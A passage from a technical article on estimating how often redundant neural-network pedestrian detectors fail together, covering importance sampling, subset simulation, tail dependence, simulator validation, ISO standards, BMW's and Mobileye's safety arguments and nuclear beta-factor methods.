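| Uniform Dirichlet prior | Four imaginary demands | 0.01% | Mean |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 75% prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 95% limit |
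| The same, with a 5% doubt about independent tests | As above | 29% | 95% limit |
| Robust alpha-factor prior | Expected α₂ between 0 and 0.25, s between 1 and 10 | 0.015% | Highest mean |
| c-approximate independence | c of at most 40 | 0.014% | 95% limit |
| Possibly perfect backup in place of B | 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, C of 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% | Mean |

The bounds in the first two rows are looser than the one from the direct count because they don't use the observation that the detectors never missed the same pedestrian. They would be the only options if the detectors had been tested separately.

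The 29% limit is high because an assessor with a 5% doubt that the test can reveal failures at all has almost no room left for other doubts in a 95% claim. It is not a realistic estimate of p_AB. At 90% confidence, the limit would be 0.02%. The other 95% limits in the table, including the 3/N bound, assume that demands are independent.

The means and the 95% limits are not directly comparable. The uniform prior's mean is 0.01%, but its 95% limit is 0.03%, the same as the direct count's. The values α₂ = 0.25 and c = 40 both come from the example table, so the rows that use them rely on another pair of networks, which failed ten times as often.

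The possibly perfect backup gives the lowest bound, but it requires a different system. That bound is still about 200 times the target of one in ten million, and C, the allowance for a fault that both channels share, makes up almost half of it.

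## Stress testing, simulation and extrapolation to rare joint failures

Engineers can observe more joint failures by testing more of the inputs that cause them, such as pedestrians in fog at night. The failure rate in such a stress test is far higher than in ordinary driving, so they then have to convert it into a probability under the operational profile. Simulation makes this approach practical but adds errors.

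### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution that favours hard conditions and gives each result a weight to correct for this. If OP(x) is the density of input x under the operational profile and q(x) is its density in the test, the weight is w(x) = OP(x)/q(x). The estimate from N tests is

p_AB ≈ (1/N) Σ F_A(x) · F_B(x) · w(x)

Suppose night fog accounts for 1 in 1,000 demands in use but half of a test of 10,000. Each foggy demand then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998:

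| Condition | Tests | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night fog | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 |
| All other | 5,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1.998 |

The estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001, or one joint failure in 10,000 demands. A random test of the same size would contain about ten foggy demands and one joint failure. To measure the contribution of fog as precisely, a random test would need about 5.5 million demands.

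As with slices, engineers have to calculate beta from the weighted rates. A's weighted failure probability is 0.52%, so the conditional co-failure probability is about 0.02, compared with 0.49 in the raw results.

The test is less informative about ordinary conditions. No joint failures occurred in its 5,000 ordinary demands, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%, six times the estimate for fog. A single joint failure among them would have tripled the total. Oversampling fog therefore helps only if the engineer has good reason to think most joint failures occur in fog.

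Any error in the assumed frequency of fog causes a proportional error in fog's contribution to the estimate. If fog accounts for 1 in 500 demands instead of 1 in 1,000, its contribution is 0.02% instead of 0.01%. The sampling interval for that contribution, 0.0092% to 0.0108%, does not account for this error. If the frequency came from 10 foggy encounters among 10,000 field records, its 95% interval would be 0.48 to 1.84 per 1,000, which alone gives a range of 0.005% to 0.018% for the contribution. Engineers can measure how often fog occurs from weather records, without labelling any pedestrians.

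For more complicated inputs, *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) describes how to reweight one set of simulations under many candidate input distributions. Each distribution gives its own failure probability, and the spread of these probabilities shows how much the estimate depends on the uncertain input frequencies.

Importance sampling could also reduce road testing, if developers chose unusually difficult routes and corrected the results for that choice. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of this. A route has many properties that can affect a car, and they warn that a route may be correlated with failures without causing them.

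### When the test distribution misses a cause

A badly chosen test distribution can produce an estimate that is much too low but looks precise. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with two separate failure regions.

For example, suppose that the brightness of a scene follows a normal distribution, and that both networks fail in extreme glare, more than 4 standard deviations above average, or in extreme darkness, more than 3.6 below. The true joint failure probability is 0.019%. If an engineer knows only about the glare failures and centres the test distribution at 4 standard deviations above average, 10,000 tests would give an estimate of about 0.0032%, with an apparent standard error of 2% of that value. The estimate is about one-sixth of the true value because the test almost never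 includes a dark scene.

The estimator is still unbiased, because a dark scene would have a very large weight if one were ever sampled. Arief and colleagues point out that ordinary diagnostics would not reveal the problem.

One precaution is to draw part of the test from the operational profile. If half of the test comes from it, no importance weight can exceed 2 and every condition has at least half its natural chance of appearing, although rare conditions may still be absent.

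Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the probability that an input falls inside it. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, provided that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. That assumption is plausible for fog and distance, but not for clothing and posture, which can't be ranked from less to more extreme.

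### Subset simulation

Subset simulation finds rare failures without a prior guess about their cause. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones that are easier to estimate. This requires a margin that shows how close each channel came to failure, as well as whether it failed.

For a pedestrian detector, the margin could be the distance at which it first reports the person, minus the distance the car needs to stop. Let m_A and m_B be the margins of the two channels. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both are negative, so its joint margin is

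M = max(m_A, m_B)

and a joint failure means M < 0. For a 2oo3 system, the joint margin is the median of the three. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly uses the median of three sensors' trigger distances to determine when the car brakes.

With thresholds b₁ > b₂ > … > 0, the joint failure probability is

p_AB = P(M < b₁) × P(M < b₂ | M < b₁) × … × P(M < 0 | M < b_last)

A typical procedure is as follows:

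1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the operational profile, run both channels on each and record M.
2. Set b₁ so that 100 scenarios fall below it. This makes the first factor 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 scenarios to produce 1,000 new ones that all have M < b₁. A Markov chain accepts or rejects each change so that the scenarios keep their natural relative frequencies below b₁.
4. Set b₂ so that 100 of the new scenarios fall below it, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.

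Seven factors of 0.1 multiply to a probability of one in ten million, which takes about 7,000 simulations to estimate. If the scenarios at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 25% of the estimate. A random test would need 160 million demands for the same precision. In practice the chains produce similar scenarios, so the error is larger.

Repeated runs can also give very uneven results. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, ran subset simulation 500 times on a simple problem. The estimates were far from normally distributed, though their logarithms were close to normal, so an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean estimate is unreliable.

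### Searches guided by one channel

The joint margin matters because a search guided by channel A alone concentrates on the conditions where A fails most often, which may be conditions where B works well. Suppose A is a camera network that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and B is a radar network. Darkness accounts for 99% of A's failures, and B always works in those cases. The other 1% involve people lying in the road, and B also fails in half of those cases. The joint failure probability is then 5 in a million, and every joint failure involves a person lying in the road.

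A search guided by A's margin would mostly produce dark scenes. If it kept 100 scenarios in proportion to their natural frequencies, there would be a 37% chance that none showed a person lying in the road. All later scenarios would then probably be dark, and the engineer would conclude that B covers every failure of A. A search guided by M would drop the dark scenes early, because B's margin in them is large.

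Even a search guided by the joint margin can move toward the less likely cause of failure. Breitung gives the example of a system that fails if either of two normally distributed quantities becomes too large. The first quantity causes failure about once in 32,000 trials, and the second about once in 3.5 million. The second quantity's margin shrinks at a constant rate as the quantity grows, while the first's barely changes until it is close to failure and then drops steeply. Breitung reports that the search moved toward the second cause and gave an estimate of the failure probability that was about 110 times too low.

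A pair of detectors could behave this way. Fog reduces both margins gradually, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian completely after little or no drop in either margin. The search would therefore move toward denser fog and might never reach the cases where a van blocks the view.

Breitung also ran the algorithm 50 times on a problem with four equally likely failure regions. It found all four in 9 runs, three in 29, two in 11 and one in 1. Averaging such runs still underestimates the failure probability. Engineers can start searches from several known types of joint failure and check whether the results agree, but agreement does not show that they have found every type. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) proposes a version that keeps scenarios in several directions at each level, so that one region is less likely to crowd out the others.

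### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many search methods try only to find failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this falsification and distinguishes it from estimating a failure probability. Falsification needs no importance weights, and one realistic joint failure is enough to show that something needs fixing.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested two search methods on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for likely errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous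 errors found so far.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Share ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

The exact number of runs saved is unknown because random sampling found no collisions. By the 3/N bound, its collision rate is at most 0.15%, so it would need on average at least 6,000 runs to find nine collisions, as the diffusion method did, and at least about 190,000 to find as many as adaptive stress testing. Each search method used 1,300 runs, including 1,000 for training, although Warner and colleagues used more runs to tune adaptive stress testing.

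Finding more collisions does not necessarily make a method more useful. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same pattern repeatedly, while the diffusion method finds more varied and more probable failures. The diffusion method found nine collisions. Four were physically unavoidable, and the planner could have prevented the other five.

None of these percentages is a collision rate for the truck. Warner and colleagues also assumed the position errors rather than measuring them from a real sensor. They set the standard deviation along the road to 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, intending this as an upper limit on a sensor's allowed error.

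Duplicates can also inflate a count of failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) discusses an evaluation with 52 scenarios, 48 of which differed from the other 4 only in objects that did not affect the car's driving. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore judges a set of generated failures by how many runs fail, how well the set matches the common types of failure, and how much of the full variety it covers.

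Other researchers do estimate rates. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses adaptive importance sampling to estimate the accident probability of OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies a method related to subset simulation to a car that changes lanes with noisy perception. Industry practitioners told the reviewers in *From Research to Practice* (2026) that they already use such methods, but that scenarios with many variable properties remain a key difficulty.

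These experiments do not measure how often two perception networks fail together. Extending a noise formula to two channels would not measure this either, because the engineer would have to specify how strongly the channels' errors are correlated, and the simulated joint failure rate would follow from that assumption. Measuring joint failures requires generating images and radar signals from the same simulated scene and running both networks on them.

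### Tail dependence

If even a simulated search is impractical, engineers can extrapolate from moderate errors, which are common, to severe ones. The extrapolation depends on whether the two channels' errors remain linked as they become more severe.

Let X_A and X_B be the sizes of the channels' errors, for example how many metres too late each detects a pedestrian. Let x_A(p) and x_B(p) be the values that each exceeds with probability p. The tail-dependence coefficient is

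λ = limit, as p → 0, of P(X_B > x_B(p) | X_A > x_A(p))

If a channel fails when its error exceeds the threshold, the probability inside the limit is the conditional co-failure probability, which equals beta here because both channels have the same p. Beta therefore approaches λ as the threshold rises.

The overall correlation does not determine λ. Suppose first that the errors follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, for which λ is zero. Then multiply both errors by the same random factor, which could represent how bad the weather is. With a suitable factor, the result is a bivariate t distribution with ν = 3 degrees of freedom. The correlation ρ is still 0.5, but now

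λ = 2 T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]) = 0.31

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. In very bad weather the factor is large and both errors become extreme together. The conditional co-failure probabilities are as follows:

| Failure probability of each channel | Normal | Shared random factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
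| 0.1% | 0.054 | 0.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 0.31 |

The two columns are similar at the 10% level, where a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.62 would match the second column. At one in ten million, the joint failure probabilities differ by a factor of about 150. A λ of zero also does not guarantee independence, since the normal pair still fails together 54 times as often as independent channels would at the 0.1% level.

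Engineers can calculate the conditional probability at several thresholds and see whether it levels off. In a test of 10,000 demands, each channel exceeds its 1% threshold 100 times, and the two models predict about 13 and 33 joint exceedances. At the 0.1% threshold they predict 0.5 and 3, too few to tell the models apart reliably. Below 0.1%, engineers have to assume the pattern continues.

### Extrapolating the joint margin

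Extreme-value analysis of the joint margin M can avoid a separate estimate of λ. The engineer fits a distribution to the smallest observed margins and extends it below zero. Suppose M is below 10 m in 100 of 10,000 encounters and below 5 m in 10 of them. If the next 5 m also reduces the count tenfold, M is below zero about once in 10,000 encounters.

Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and others that used this approach to predict collisions from near-misses in ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a test that counts collisions, but they depended strongly on how the researchers measured near-misses.

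The main weakness of extrapolation for neural networks is that a failure may have no near-misses. A detector that usually reports people 60 m away may never report someone lying in the road, so its margin goes from large to negative with no small values in between. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* fits its example model of detection distance only to encounters in which the sensor did not fail, and treats complete failures separately. The extrapolation then covers late detections, and joint failures to detect someone at all still have to be counted.

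### Simulator errors and unmodelled hazards

A simulated joint failure may be an artefact. If the simulator draws fog as a flat grey layer unlike anything in the training images, both networks may fail on pedestrians they would detect in real fog. Simulation can also underestimate the joint failure rate. A simulated radar that never suffers from reflections will detect too many of the objects the camera misses.

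Adaptive searches make the problem of simulator artefacts worse because they concentrate on scenes with the smallest margin. Suppose a graphics fault makes a pedestrian's coat transparent in 1 scene in 100,000, and both networks miss that pedestrian. If the true joint failure probability is 1 in 10 million, about 99% of the failures the search finds will involve transparent coats, and the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

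Checking the simulator against each network separately is not enough. Suppose engineers record 1,000 scenes on a test track and rebuild each one in the simulator:

| | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Simulator | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The simulator reproduces each channel's miss rate exactly but doubles the number of joint misses. Engineers therefore have to compare the joint results, preferably scene by scene. A test track is simpler than a real road, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, so agreement on the track does not validate the simulator for a crowded street. They also report that a car's behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested scenarios, so a good match at two visibility levels may not hold at the levels between them.

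A hazard that the simulator cannot produce does not affect the estimate, however many simulations the engineer runs. If the simulated pedestrians can only stand or walk, the estimate assigns a probability of zero to people lying in the road. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to describe every influence that may occur in the real world.

Engineers can check random field recordings for scenes that the simulator could not have generated. If they find none in 30,000 recordings, the 3/N bound still allows such scenes to make up 1 in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, both channels fail on all such scenes, which would make the joint failure probability 1,000 times the target of one in ten million.

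## How co-failure estimates are used in safety arguments

A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A joint failure estimate matters most when the developer claims that redundancy lets each channel be less reliable than the whole system. Standards give little guidance on how to support that claim. BMW models the causes of failure its channels share, Mobileye relies on the differences between its sensors, and some nuclear engineers choose a beta factor by judgement.

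### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Its numerical targets are for random hardware failures. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* gives the limit as one failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D and one in 10 million hours for ASIL C. For software faults, developers instead follow non-statistical measures that depend on the ASIL, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*.

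According to ISO's summary (2018), Part 9 of the standard requires an analysis of dependent failures. ISO is due to revise the 2018 edition. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, written for the 2011 edition, describes this analysis as a check on whether a single event or cause could defeat elements that are supposed to be independent. These descriptions suggest that developers must look for shared causes but need not calculate how often they occur. A developer whose two networks learned from the same wrong labels would have to find and deal with that cause, but would not have to give it a beta factor.

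ISO 26262 also gives little credit for redundancy between imperfect sensors. It lets developers split a strict requirement between two elements with lower ASILs, but only if each element meets the original requirement by itself. BMW's sensor channels occasionally miss objects, so none of them meets the requirement alone, and BMW concludes that each channel has to keep the original ASIL.

ISO 21448 covers cases such as a detector missing a pedestrian without any fault in its hardware or code. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into targets for components, but BMW finds it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, assumes that developers already have these targets. BMW's summary of ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't mention any measure of diversity between models.

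Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 on how much road testing is enough. The draft suggests about as much testing for a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away until prompted to take over, as for a Level 2 car, whose driver must supervise it constantly. They note that the usual calculation would require an infeasible test distance for the higher levels of automation.

### BMW's 2oo3 example

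BMW's first Level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework behind the system uses simplified examples whose numbers are not meant to be realistic. In one, a camera, a lidar and a radar each watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively.

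BMW estimates each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), the mean that follows from a uniform prior. This gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the whole system as one unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the assumption of independence reduces the data a hundredfold.

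An error correlation of φ between each pair of sensors adds φσ_iσ_j to each product p_i p_j. The result is a range because the rate of triple failures remains unknown:

| Correlation between each pair | System failures per 100,000 encounters | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 to 6.7 | 3 to 6 times |
| 0.1 | 28 to 57 | 26 to 52 times |

The lower figures apply if the third sensor fails whenever the first two do, and the higher ones if all three never fail together.

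The 1,000 encounters cannot show which row is right. Even with correlations of 0.1, the system would have a 57% to 75% chance of getting through the test without a failure. BMW also gives only a separate count of misses for each sensor. If the second sensor's one miss occurred in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's two, the whole system failed once in 1,000 encounters.

The effect on test planning is just as large. In another BMW example, a stopped car partly blocks the lane. The car meets this situation once in 50 hours, a collision causes severe injury 10% of the time, and BMW allows one such injury in a billion hours. The system may therefore fail in 5 of 10 million such situations. Using BMW's estimator and assuming no failures in the test, the amount of testing is as follows:

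| Approach | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| Test the whole system | 2 million |
| Test each sensor, independent failures | 2,450 |
| Test each sensor, correlations of 0.1 | 200,000 to 600,000 |

### BMW's dependent performance analysis

BMW assumes independence only as a first step. Its dependent performance analysis then models the conditions that affect several parts of the system at once. With the steps before and after it, the procedure is roughly as follows:

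1. Engineers vary conditions on a test track and measure the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle. They keep every condition with a clear effect, and also weak ones that affect several channels.
2. They draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Rain, for example, both shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so treating these effects as independent could underestimate the risk.
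3. They use fleet data to model how often conditions occur together, and test data to model each channel's detection distance under those conditions.
4. They simulate many random situations from the model and calculate how often the car would collide and injure someone.

The first step needs a good experimental design. BMW gives an example using data generated from a formula in which the angle of the stopped car matters only at high speed. Engineers who change one condition at a time find no effect from the angle, because they vary it only at low speed. They then test all 16 combinations of four conditions and find a clear effect, with slightly fewer runs in total.

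The simulation also shows which conditions contribute most to the risk. In the blocked-lane example, the estimated injury rate was about ten times the total allowed. Speed was the main cause because it shortened all three sensors' detection distances and lengthened the braking distance. BMW's remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

This analysis handles late detections better than complete misses. Even for late detections, the conditions in one example explained only about 48% of the variance in log detection distance, and BMW treated the rest as independent noise. If that noise also has shared causes, such as an unusual paint colour, the model underestimates joint failures. BMW suggests modelling any correlation that engineers find in the unexplained errors.

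For complete misses, BMW splits the data by any distinct common cause it can identify. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pedestrian encounters, including all three misses, happened in rain. Applying the same formulas separately to the rainy and dry encounters then gives a system failure probability of about 11 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The calculation still assumes independence within each group.

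Where BMW finds no common cause of failure, it cites different sensors and separate training data as evidence that failures are independent. Separate data only modestly lowered the correlation between Gottschalk and colleagues' image classifiers, so BMW has to rely mainly on the different sensors. BMW mentions the beta-factor model as an alternative but says its parameter is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

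### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye proposes a majority vote among three independently developed sensing subsystems that use different technologies. It bases its case for low dependence between their errors on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye expects it to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that are not there, so these errors would not combine into a joint miss or a joint false alarm.

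The argument gives a good reason to choose such sensors. But Mobileye plans to support a target of one error in a billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of driving, which works only if the subsystems fail nearly independently. If each subsystem makes one miss and one false alarm in that time, the vote meets the target only if pairs fail together at most 1.7 times as often as independent channels would (c in the earlier section on bounds). Fog could push joint failures above this limit, because it can weaken a lidar's reflections from a distant car that the camera may also miss.

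Weast makes a similar argument for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. He proposes a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem, each able to drive the car alone, because a single system that combines all the sensors might fail if mud covered one camera. He also takes this separation as grounds for multiplying the failure rates, but both subsystems could still fail on the same difficult scene. His figures are one failure in 10,000 hours for each subsystem and a goal of one joint failure in 10 million hours. If each hour is treated as one trial, the pair misses that goal when φ is more than about 0.0009.

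### A beta factor for software

Nuclear engineers face the same lack of data when they replace analogue safety systems with digital ones. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) explain that they use graded judgements because they have too few operating records to estimate a beta factor for software.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, apply the beta-factor method to a digital reactor shutdown system. They adapt Humphreys' hardware checklist by changing the beta scale to run from 0.001 to 0.999, because identical copies of software can share almost all their failures, and by giving more weight to diversity and separation. They call this a preliminary solution.

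The system has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. The software gets the worst grade for redundancy and diversity, and good grades for safety culture and control of the environment. The resulting software betas are 0.429 for failures of all eight processors and 0.568 for failures of the two in one division. The corresponding hardware betas are 0.045 and 0.123.

Each processor belongs to both groups, so the method subtracts both betas from its total failure probability:

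| Part of a processor's software failures | Share | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all eight processors | 42.9% | 0.0000803 |
| Shared within one division | 56.8% | 0.0001062 |
| That processor alone | 0.3% | 0.0000006 |
| Total | 100% | 0.0001871 |

The result is sensitive to the grades. The two betas differ only because separation between divisions gets a slightly better grade than separation within a division. If both got the within-division grade, both betas would be 0.568. Their sum would exceed 1, which would make the probability of one processor failing alone negative.

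The total is also uncertain because it comes from BAHAMAS, a method that *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) describes as giving a rough estimate when test data are very limited.

Bao and colleagues estimate that the whole shutdown system fails 1.27 times in a million demands, and that over 95% of those failures come from control rods that mechanically fail to drop. They conclude that shared software failures hardly matter, but this must depend on the reactor having other means of shutting down, because they also estimate that a software failure in all eight processors is about 60 times more likely than a failure of the whole system. The beta factor would matter far more for two neural networks with no such backup.

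### Arguments for and against a number

The best argument for stating beta explicitly is that multiplying two failure probabilities already assumes zero dependence, which is hard to defend for channels that do the same task. A stated beta of 5% to 40% is a poor estimate, but a reviewer can vary it, find the value at which the safety claim fails, and ask whether the evidence rules that value out. BMW's figure of 1.1 in 100,000 has no such range.

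Engineers can also use a numerical estimate to decide where diversity is worth its cost. One approach from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, is to assume that shared software failures disable the entire system and then check the effect on plant risk. Bao and colleagues argue that this can greatly understate the safety of a digital system and lead to expensive diversity that barely reduces the risk.

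Opponents reply that a beta for systematic faults is not a measured frequency. A design mistake is either present or absent, and no record exists of how often similar teams make the same one. tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that the analysis of systematic failures under ISO 26262 does not address their probability. Grades from A to E are too coarse to support a beta of 0.429, but in a fault tree that figure looks like a failure rate measured on thousands of valves. The required reliability is too high for any practical test to show that the figure is wrong. Engineers who find that two networks learned from the same wrong labels can fix the problem, but they may stop investigating before then if they have already assigned the problem a beta of 10%.

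These objections are convincing against choosing a single value by judgement, but they apply equally to choosing zero. An engineer who thinks nobody can quantify the dependence should not multiply the channels' failure probabilities, because that assumes independence. For BMW's three sensors, the earlier 2oo3 bound, which requires no assumption about dependence, is 0.3%, about 270 times the estimate under independence. Anyone who claims a lower probability than this bound has to count joint failures or state an assumption about dependence, preferably as a range.

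Part of this dispute is easier to settle for neural networks than for reactor software, because neural networks fail often enough on ordinary inputs for engineers to measure the dependence between their failures there. Engineers need to rely on judgement only for the rare inputs that the test does not cover.

### What to report

A reader can check a co-failure estimate only if the report includes the information behind it. For the example pair, with the day and night slices used earlier, a report could contain the following:

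| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | A network fails if it does not report the pedestrian in an image at the middle confidence threshold. A joint failure is a miss by both on the same image. |
| Counts | Both right 9,840; only A wrong 60; only B wrong 60; both wrong 40 |
| Interval | Joint failure rate 0.40%, 95% interval 0.29% to 0.54% if images are independent; number of separate scenes and drives |
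| Operational profile | 10% of encounters at night, with the source of that figure |
| Label checks | Who reviewed the 160 errors and a sample of the other images, whether they saw the networks' outputs, and how many labels they changed |
| Slices | Day: 5 joint failures in 9,000; night: 35 in 1,000; whether the engineers chose the slices before seeing the results |
| Conditions not tested | Snow, unlit country roads, people lying in the road |

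The four counts are more useful than beta alone because a reader can calculate beta, φ and the other pairwise outcome statistics from them. The report should also identify the exact versions of both networks, since retraining either one makes the counts out of date. BMW recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data so that the data cannot influence the design, and the report can state whether the developer did this.

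If the safety case uses a joint failure probability lower than the counts can support, the report has to state the assumption behind the lower figure. For BMW's example, that assumption would be a correlation of zero, and the report would also give the results for correlations of 0.01 and 0.1.

The developer can also use the list of untested conditions to decide what to watch for once the system is in use. BMW describes a team that reviews, around the clock, every emergency manoeuvre its fleet makes when the system reaches its limits. If unexpected incidents cluster on a stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there.
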